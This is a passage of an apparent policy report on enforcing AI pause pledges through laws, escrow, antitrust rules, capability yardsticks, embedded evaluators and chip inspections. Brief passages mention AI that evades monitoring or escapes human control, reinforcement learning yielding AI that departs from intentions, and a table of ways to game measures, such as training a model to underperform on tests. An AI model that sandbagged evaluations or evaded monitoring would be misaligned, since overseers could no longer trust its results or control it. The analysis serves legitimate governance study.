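### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

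California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A promise a company writes into its framework therefore becomes a legal duty. If Anthropic added its 14-day wait to its framework, using a new model for AI research on the tenth day would probably break the law.

The penalty would also be small. The Attorney General can seek at most $1 million per violation, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Anthropic takes in that much every eight minutes at its reported revenue of $65 billion a year. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith. They also kept risk assessments of models for internal use confidential, so rivals can't see the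 assessments of the models that would matter most in a race.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own framework. It was the first model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The group argued that if the framework was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but did not say that it would bring a case.

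A company can also change its framework. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said that under SB 53, companies basically have to adopt a safety plan of their choice, can change it as needed, and must not violate it or lie about it. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training. A law that enforces voluntary promises may encourage companies to promise less.

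New York's RAISE Act is similar, while the European Union's AI Act imposes duties of its own.

| Law | What it enforces | Maximum penalty | Who enforces it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company's published framework, and incident reports | $1 million per violation | California's Attorney General | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | New York's Attorney General | January 2027 |
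| EU AI Act | Assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more | The European Commission | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

A fine of three percent of Anthropic's revenue would be almost $2 billion, which is enough to be a deterrent. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. But it has had these powers for only four months, and the Act doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. A company determined to race could also give up its European customers. The American state laws are easier to undo, because Congress can override them with a weaker federal law.

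### Investors, directors and trustees

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, and American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything important to the value of their shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission can seek fines, and shareholders who lost money can sue. If Anthropic announced that it had paused pretraining but secretly continued, it would be making a false statement about a present fact, which is the easiest kind to punish.

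Securities law is much weaker against a change of mind, because a company that sincerely planned to slow down and later decided not to has not lied. Shareholders also have to show that they lost money, so they would have little to claim if Anthropic's share price rose after it broke a pledge. The law can therefore make a company more truthful about its pace without making it slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI are *public benefit corporations*, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This duty protects directors who choose to slow down, but does little to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, and judges accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest. The board and a majority of shareholders can also agree to give up the status.

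Trustees with no financial stake in a company may enforce its pledge more strictly. In the design Anthropic published in 2023, such trustees would choose most of the company's directors. The trustees could replace directors who broke a pledge, but they would not have to. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trustees' powers without their consent.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California, among other things, that a safety committee of its non-profit parent could halt a model's release. That power would not necessarily stop OpenAI from racing to develop models it didn't release. Formal control can also fail under pressure, as it did in 2023 when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

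### Money that a company would lose

A company could set a larger penalty for breaking its pledge by putting money in *escrow*. An independent agent would hold the deposit, return it with interest if the company kept the pledge, and pay it to someone else otherwise. If the company used a bond instead, a bank or insurer would guarantee the payment.

The deposit has to be very large to deter cheating. Suppose that racing in secret is worth $20 billion to a company, and that auditors would catch it half the time. A company that cheated would lose half of its deposit on average, so the deposit has to exceed $40 billion. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November and might be able to afford that, but a smaller developer could not.

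A public fund would be a better recipient of the forfeited money than rivals, who would profit from making false accusations. A deposit large enough to deter racing might need a statute to authorize it, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contractual penalty that is out of proportion to the harm from the breach. If all the parties to the deal came to prefer racing, they could also agree to take their money back.

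### Pledges that wait for others

A company that fears falling behind can make a pledge that takes effect only once its rivals have made it too. Suppose that two companies would otherwise race, and that the pledge binds them once it takes effect. In the assurance game, a company that signs gets 4 if its rival also signs. If the rival refuses, the pledge never takes effect, both race, and each gets 2, the same as if the company had refused. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that signs gets 3 if its rival signs and 1 if it doesn't, while a company that refuses always gets 1.

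Signing is never worse than refusing in either game, so a company no longer has to be two-thirds sure that its rival will hold back before it commits. This works only if the pledge is binding. If companies could break it undetected, each would again have to worry about being the only one to hold back.

A pledge among more than two companies needs a rule for how many must join before it takes effect. The Paris climate agreement required ratification by 55 countries that together produced at least 55 percent of emissions, and it took effect within a year. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests requires ratification by 44 named countries and is still not in force. If a pledge required every frontier developer to join, any one of them could block it, but requiring only most of them would leave the others free to race.

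A dangerous discovery can also serve as the trigger. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a scheme of this kind in 2023:

1. Developers or auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. The other developers receive a warning and also pause work on similar models.
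4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model reaches a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a joint contract with financial penalties and an independent arbitrator. They could also each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would test their models and tell them all when to pause and resume. Alaga and Schuett find the shared auditor especially promising, but think the law should eventually require pauses.

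One proposal is to tie penalties to revenue, since a company could otherwise pay the penalty and carry on. Another is for cloud providers to cut off computing power during a pause. Companies might abuse such a scheme by triggering a pause to catch up when they are behind or to hold back competitors when they are ahead.

The proposal does not specify how dangerous a model has to be, or which other models count as similar. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93 percent agreed that developers should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities. The experts might have agreed much less about a specific threshold.

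*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, proposes a pledge by employees instead. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI for at least K months if at least N employees at every frontier developer signed. The developers provisionally include Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the leading American companies. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work but do only safety research.

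A website would show how many people had signed at each company, without naming the companies, and would keep signatories' names secret until enough had joined. Secrecy would protect them from their employers only if the site could check where they worked without alerting those employers, and the post gives no sure way to do that. Foreign researchers who lost their jobs might also have only 60 days to find a new visa sponsor.

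This would be a more demanding promise than signing the July statement, so it would be a better signal. But the only penalty for breaking it would be embarrassment, and signatories could withdraw beforehand. The researchers' power may also be shrinking as AI does more of their work.

A pledge that several parties can rely on needs four things:

- a trigger that starts it;
- a defined limit on what the parties may do;
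- an exit condition that ends it;
- a judge who settles disputes.

Anthropic named three of the four in June, when it wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". The researchers' pledge has a trigger and an end date, though the values of N and K have not been set. It has no judge to decide whether someone who stayed at work was really doing safety research.

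### The antitrust obstacle

In the United States, competitors who agree to a joint pause may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under the *rule of reason*. But they condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, including most deals between competitors to limit output. A pause could look like such a deal.

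A good motive might not protect an agreement from antitrust law. Felstead recounts a case in which an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on what the Sherman Act stands for.

The antitrust risk of a pause depends on its design. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. A joint contract between companies carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still limit another's output. A statute ordering companies to stop would remove most of the risk, because they would be obeying the law rather than conspiring with each other.

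On 18 September, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down. They want an injunction and triple damages. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements, treating Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), it does not claim that the executives' fears about safety are fake.

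Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to begin work, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). The complaint uses both statements as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to companies slowing down individually. So slowing down alone, as in Sacks's dare, is also the legally safest course.

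The plaintiffs in the lawsuit claim that the September statements amounted to a real agreement, while many critics of the statements take them less seriously. Because of the lawsuit, publicly calling for joint restraint now carries some legal risk. If companies expect to be sued for responding to each other's public statements, even those that sincerely want restraint may say less.

The Trump administration has shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulations and an exemption, though he was giving his personal opinion (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has called the companies' request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.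 In the spring, the Justice Department's antitrust chief had sounded more flexible, telling reporters he was open to "creative solutions" but would still crack down on unlawful collaboration (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*).

Official guidance might be easier to get than an exemption. The two federal agencies withdrew their general guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and began consulting on a replacement in February 2026, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026). Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

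Several of them suggested *business review letters*, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter could make a pause agreement much safer to sign. But it would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, so a pause with firm commitments and penalties would be safer under a statute.

### A vague pledge, rewritten

Anthropic's conditional pledge in June had a rough trigger but no defined limit, exit or judge. The version below adds all three, with names and numbers that are only illustrative.

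| Part | What Anthropic wrote | A binding version |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "we expect that we would" | Anthropic will |
| Limit | "slow down or temporarily pause" | Start no training run larger than its largest so far, and use no newly finished model for AI research |
| Trigger | "if other developers at or near the frontier also did so" | Once OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX have signed the same terms |
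| Checking | "in a verifiable manner" | One auditor inspects all five companies and reports every month |
| Exit | Nothing | The pause ends after six months, or earlier if an outside developer overtakes all five on agreed tests |
| Judge | Nothing | Three independent arbitrators rule on any dispute within 14 days |
| Penalty | Nothing | Anthropic puts $20 billion in escrow, which goes to a public fund if it breaks the pledge |
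| Changes | Nothing | All five companies and the arbitrators must agree |

The trigger leaves out Chinese developers, so the pause could begin without them. The exit clause would then release the five companies if a Chinese rival overtook them. Anthropic might prefer to require Chinese participation, but it would have to state that requirement.

The limit covers the use of new models as well as the size of training runs. Otherwise, as Alaga and Schuett warn, companies could keep improving their methods during the pause and advance rapidly once it ended. The limit might also stop some useful safety research, so a sincere company could reasonably ask for exceptions, though each one would give the arbitrators more to disagree about.

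If the auditor had an 80 percent chance of catching a breach, the deposit would deter Anthropic from cheating for any gain below $16 billion. A decisive lead could be worth far more, so the deposit is better suited to a six-month pause today than to the last months before superintelligence.

This agreement has almost every feature that worries antitrust lawyers, so the companies would probably need a statute before they could safely sign it.

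### Treaties, statutes and escrow between states

Treaties can set out the same four parts, but a powerful state can usually ignore a court, so the penalty for a breach has to come mainly from the other member states. Most arms control treaties also let a state leave. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. A notice period is still useful because it gives rivals some warning.

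The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had an unusually strong penalty. If one of the main participants complained of a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to stop them, so Russia or China could not protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025 and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China rejected this as unlawful. An AI treaty could use a similar procedure to restore chip export controls.

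When the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018, Iran had no comparable way to punish it. An AI agreement would need to ensure that either side would lose something by breaking its pledge.

A state can also bind itself by passing a law, without a treaty. In 1992 the US Congress halted American nuclear testing for nine months, allowed a few tests after that, and banned all testing from the end of September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, which lifted the ban, but the United States did not resume testing in response.

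Congress could pass a law barring government-funded AI training above a set limit unless a rival exceeded that limit. Repealing it would require a public vote in Congress, which would at least warn other countries. A Chinese law would reassure rivals less, because the Communist Party controls both the legislature and the courts.

States have used escrow successfully even with enemies. In January 1981 the United States moved almost $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England, under the control of Algeria's central bank. Iran would get its share only after Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left the country. Neither side had to trust the other, but the exchange was quick and Algeria could easily see whether the hostages had left. A pledge about AI would have to last for years, and breaches would be much harder to detect.

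*Demonstrating Restraint* also considers escrow, but includes it among its speculative mechanisms, some of which depend on technology that does not exist yet. The paper distinguishes costly signals from *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that make breaking a promise very difficult or impossible. To back a promise not to race, a state could destroy some of its chips, or put them in a neutral country that would switch them off if the state broke its promise.

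Giving up chips avoids the power shift problem because a state without enough chips can't race, however much it wants to. A fine, by contrast, has to grow with the gain from racing. But the host country might seize the chips, and the state that gave them up could hide others at home. It could also buy new ones, so the guarantee would last only as long as others could limit its supply.

### Fixing the signal in advance

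A state can also bind itself to reveal its intentions without binding itself to act on them. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) studies a state that wants to deter an attack but doesn't yet know how much it will care about the territory at stake. Before finding out, the state commits to a rule for which costly action it will take if it turns out to be willing to fight, and which it will take if it isn't.

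Such a signal normally has to be expensive enough that a state that won't fight would not copy it. If the rule fixes what each type of state will do, copying is impossible. The two types then only have to act differently, so a state can use the cheapest signal available. A small military exercise could be as informative as a huge one. The rule can even reverse the usual meaning, so that spending money reveals weakness and doing nothing reveals strength.

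Sawada and colleagues suggest that laws or automated systems could enforce the rule. They compare it with DEFCON, the American system that links levels of threat to planned military preparations. A large enough penalty for backing down still works better, so their method is most useful when a state can't create one.

The result is about threats, but the same reasoning can apply to promises of restraint. Suppose a company is equally likely to have assurance or prisoner's dilemma payoffs next year. Its rival has assurance payoffs and will restrain only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the company will too. Without a signal, the rival is only half sure, so both race and the company gets 2 or 1 depending on its payoffs, an average of 1.5.

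Now suppose the company has committed to letting an auditor announce which payoffs it turns out to have. If the company wants joint restraint, its rival believes the auditor and both hold back, which gives the company a payoff of 4. Otherwise both race, and the company gets 1. Its average payoff rises to 2.5, minus the small cost of the audit.

Companies that rivals distrust have the most to gain from such a rule, which can leave an already trusted company worse off. If the chance of assurance payoffs were 80 percent, the rival would hold back without a signal, and the company would get a payoff of 4 whichever type it turned out to be. With the rule, its average payoff would fall to 3.4.

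This approach could be especially helpful for promises of restraint, because it stops a company that intends to race from gaining trust by outspending a sincere one.

The rule is harder to apply in practice. The company has to accept it before knowing what it will want, and an auditor then has to discover the company's real intentions, which the company may try to hide and which may change after the announcement. The auditor would also have to keep reporting, because a promise of restraint has to hold every day, whereas a threat may only have to be believable during a crisis.

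### The same devices can enforce threats

Whoever can make binding promises can also make binding threats. Sawada and colleagues show that a large penalty for backing down can make war more likely, because it may force a state to fight when it would otherwise have given way.

A conditional pledge is also a threat, since each party will race if the others do. If the pledge ends automatically when an auditor reports a breach, one mistaken report could restart the race for everyone. A government could go further and pass a law requiring it to sabotage a rival's data centres if the rival's models exceeded some threshold. That might deter the rival, but a faulty measurement might then start a war.

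Giving the accused party time to dispute the finding would make such mistakes less dangerous, but it would also let a party that really was cheating get further ahead.

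## Could a broken pledge be detected and answered in time?

A fine or a forfeited deposit deters cheating only if someone notices it while the other parties can still respond. The *response window* is the time a party has to detect and answer a rival's secret advance before it becomes decisive. To detect a breach, the parties must first agree on what to measure, and OpenAI and Anthropic had not done so by early December 2026.

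### A yardstick for progress

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text. If it gives the piece that really comes next a probability of one in eight on average, its perplexity is 8. A better predictor might average one in six, for a perplexity of 6. (The average is a geometric one. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two always rise and fall together.)

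Developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a set milestone. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as a first step, while conceding that they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

The figures also show that the measure largely misses progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining strength. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A perplexity cap set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but little else until the end of 2025.

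Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The first is that a model with a lower loss can be less capable, as OpenAI's figures suggest. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, but it scored 137 on a combined measure of capability and o3 scored 149, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

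Kaplan also thinks a company could cheat while giving up almost nothing, by adjusting its training so that the loss looks worse but the model is just as strong. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on text containing one, because it gives that text zero probability, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily spot that trick, but there are probably subtler ones.

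The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce AI that departs from people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could also spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

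AI could keep improving under a cap. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among models anyone can download, capability at the same perplexity rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of such models (the plausible range is 35 to 75 percent). If the same were true of the leading companies, the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 7 points a year under a cap, instead of 14. Ivanov is unsure that the same would be true, since companies that couldn't improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

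Even so, halving the pace would be a much bigger slowdown than Anthropic's 14-day wait. Larsen and his co-authors therefore favour a perplexity limit, despite its faults, as long as a reasonable third party applies it, but Pachocki names no such party.

Kaplan would also track the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Another option is to limit the computing power that companies use to make models more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to define which work counts toward that limit so that companies can't escape it by renaming their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up progress.

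| Yardstick | What it misses | How a company might get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Gains from reinforcement learning | Make the loss look worse than it needs to be |
| Tests of finished models | Models still in training | Train a model to do badly on the tests |
| Computing power used in training | More efficient methods | Train a small model on a larger one's answers |
| Computing power spent on capabilities research | Ideas that need little computing power | Describe the research as safety or product work |

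Each of these tricks works best against one measure, so a pledge that used several measures would be harder to evade. It would also give the parties more to argue about. A rival would probably learn most from combining perplexity, which companies can measure early in a model's development, with tests of the finished model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Someone outside the company has to take these measurements, or at least check them. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a non-profit evaluator, would get employee-like access. They have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove some sensitive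 information.

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they examine.

OpenAI followed in November with four organisations that test or study AI models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms set out in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. Delays are a particular problem for a pledge because rivals need to learn of a breach while they can still respond.

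METR's first results from Anthropic show what such access can achieve and where it falls short. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, though less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version that METR read. Its best estimate there was a factor of just under two, but it considered a higher one plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

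Outsiders could not have learned this from the public report. But they still can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to disclose the removal and to describe which of its conclusions depended on the missing evidence. The four companies in a pilot study in February and March had removed almost nothing important to the conclusions (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)).

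A rival therefore has to trust METR as well as Anthropic. That is easier than trusting Anthropic alone, since METR doesn't gain if Anthropic wins the race, though METR may depend on Anthropic for continued access.

Evaluators may also be unable to judge reliably how dangerous a model is. Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, worries that people are talking about "verifying" pledges before the science can support it (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). Companies rarely make safety claims that anyone could clearly prove false, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to escape human control.

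Pledges can avoid much of this difficulty if they limit something simpler. For example, people with an employee's access could probably give a yes or no answer on whether Anthropic has started pretraining a new model, without revealing how the model works. Readers of the forum LessWrong could only guess whether the company's six-week delay was real, but an evaluator with that access could check.

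### Inspecting another country

A pledge between states needs inspections that both governments accept, because American inspectors can't work inside a Chinese developer just by asking. The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, which Gan uses as a test case. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and developers could train models only at audited sites. Both sides would also open up their research.

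Inspectors could start counting chips at the factory, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones. They would compare the number produced with the number each country declared, then visit data centres and check a sample of serial numbers. Even small gaps could matter. If a country has acquired 5 million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 97 percent of them, the other 150,000 may be broken, in storage, or in use to train a frontier model in secret.

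A secret site with 150,000 chips would need roughly 200 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city, and a lot of cooling. Satellites and electricity records would help inspectors find it. Splitting the chips between many smaller sites would make them harder to find but also slower to use.

Inspectors at a declared data centre can see the chips but not what the chips are doing. The operator would therefore have to declare each large training run and keep records of it. If 100,000 chips worked for 30 days and the declared runs accounted for only 20 days of that work, the operator would have to explain the rest. Inspectors could also repeat a small part of a run to check that the records were genuine.

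These checks work best for pretraining, which uses many chips for a long time. Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that new AI laws assumed better models would come from bigger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Pretraining improved quickly in 2026, so Caputo's suggestion that it might be "hitting a wall" has not held up, but the warning still applies to inspection. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that the usual count of a model's computing power often leaves out what was used to produce artificial training data, or to run the larger model from which a smaller one learns.

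Research is harder to detect than hardware because a better training method may need only small experiments, and the result fits in a file or in someone's memory. Developers could obey every declared limit during a pause and still accumulate such methods to use if they later broke the pledge, much as the Soviet Union secretly prepared new tests during the moratorium that began in 1958. Others might also steal or leak the unused methods. Larsen and his co-authors would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well as training runs, though inspectors would find the research limit much harder to verify than a limit on chips.

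### What inspectors might learn

Opening up research would help to close this gap, but few governments would welcome it. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that rivals seldom agree to limit weapons mainly because the openness needed to show that a side is complying can also threaten its security. For some weapons, no level of openness is enough to show compliance without creating that threat. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, when full openness about its weapons would have shown its enemies how weak it was.

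This problem is severe for AI. A list of a country's data centres would help saboteurs choose targets. Researchers who check that nobody is working on a better training method have to know what one would look like, and if they found one, they could take it back to their own country. Anthropic's reason for removing METR's evidence was a similar commercial concern, that it might accelerate other developers.

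Inspectors can lose secrets by accident too. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year. In March, attackers stole a key that let them use public models at METR's expense. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained anything sensitive, but an evaluator that holds the secrets of several AI companies is an obvious target.

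A neutral inspector who reports only whether a data centre has exceeded its limit reveals much less than one who publishes a full assessment. This is a good reason to limit things that inspectors can count, even if those things are imperfect measures of progress.

### How long a pause could last

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* puts numbers on how much inspection a pause between two countries would need. One country leads, and the other is six months behind. Each can stop developing more capable AI or continue in secret, and the payoffs are the same for both:

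| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and the other keeps waiting | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both countries would cheat if nobody checked. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, the expected payoff from cheating is 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*, or 3.2 − 2.2*q*. A country that keeps its word gets 2.5, which is at least as good once *q* reaches about 32 percent, so inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a breach.

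Inspectors have to catch a violation before the cheating country catches up or pulls decisively ahead. If they would make *m* discoveries a month on average, the chance of at least one within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This chance reaches 32 percent when *mw* is 0.383, which for a 12-month window requires an *m* of about 0.032, or one discovery every 31 months. If the window is half as long, inspections have to be twice as intensive for the same chance.

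In the model, inspections at intensity *m* reduce each country's payoff by 27 times *m*. Each country gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, so neither will accept a reduction larger than that, which limits *m* to 0.0556. At that intensity, an agreement can hold only while the response window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this minimum the critical window.

The time available to detect and answer cheating shrinks during the pause even if everyone complies, because both countries' stocks of chips keep growing while their models stay the same. If the follower starts to cheat in the second year, it has the same gap to close as it did at the start but more computing power, so it can catch up sooner.

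| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspection | Payoff left from pausing (racing pays 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. By month 24, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. If inspections cost half as much, the agreement can hold until month 31.8, when too little of the planned three-year pause would remain for a cheat to catch up. If they cost twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Gan counts only the resources that inspections use. If governments valued the secrets they might lose at as much as the inspections cost, the total would double and there would be no agreement.

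Slow reactions shorten the agreement too. If the leader needs two months to restart its own development, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Keeping researchers and data centres ready would let a country restart faster, but it would also make cheating easier for that country.

On the other hand, both countries could agree to do equal amounts of safety research during the pause, with inspectors checking that they did. This makes the pause safer and so more valuable, and in the model it extends the agreement to month 25.5.

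Deterrence here means only that cheating brings no net gain on average. A country that cheated would still escape timely detection 68 percent of the time. Reducing that to 10 percent would take six times as much inspection and cost more than three times what either country would accept.

### How far to trust the dates

Most of the inputs are assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs, the cost of inspection and the leader's 12-month response window. The six-month lag and the 12 months the follower initially needs to catch up come from judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is decisive in itself. In the model's own simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the leader, but the leader would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

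The figure of 18.9 months is therefore an illustration. The direction of the change depends far less on the assumptions, because more computing power shortens the time a cheater needs under almost any of them.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. Epoch AI estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. But in November it estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6 times in a year, which means doubling about every five and a half months.

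Gan's formula for two equally capable countries shows how much this matters. Suppose a 12-month lead would be decisive, and let *g* be the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is half that of computing power because extra chips bring diminishing returns. The last workable month is then

(1/*g*) × ln[(e^(12*g*) − 1) / (e^(6.89*g*) − 1)].

| Computing power doubles every | Last workable month |
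|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 11.6 |
| 6 months (Gan's assumption) | 12.4 |
| 9 months | 17.1 |

Epoch expects the faster growth to slow, so nine months may be the better guide to a future pause, and Gan's timeline may be slightly too short. Governments could also slow the growth by limiting how many new chips each side installs.

Closely matched rivals have less time to detect and answer a breach. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement could start unless inspections became much cheaper. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they may be in this position. They can partly compensate by hosting evaluators permanently, which should reveal a breach much sooner than occasional visits.

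### Would anyone respond?

Detecting a breach deters cheating only if the other side would respond. In Gan's example it would, because the waiting country values restarting at 1.0 and continuing to wait at 0.6.

The answer changes if racing is more dangerous. In the example, a race has a 40 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the chance were 80 percent, restarting would be worth −0.2, while waiting would be worth at least 0, even if a country racing alone were just as dangerous. The betrayed country would therefore do better to let its rival go ahead. Inspections, however good, would not deter a rival that understood this.

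Gan also tried the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race from the start of the pause has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. At those risks, no amount of inspection could support an agreement for the first 6.1 months. After that, safety research would have lowered the danger enough to make a threat to race believable, but the agreement could hold only until month 10.4.

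The more sincerely a government fears AI, the harder it may find it to hold a rival to a pause, because nobody would believe that it would race in response. It would need a response it was willing to carry out, such as restoring export controls or claiming a deposit, and it would have to act early. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that states usually hold each other to account through repeated dealings, and a country with a decisive lead might no longer need anyone's cooperation.

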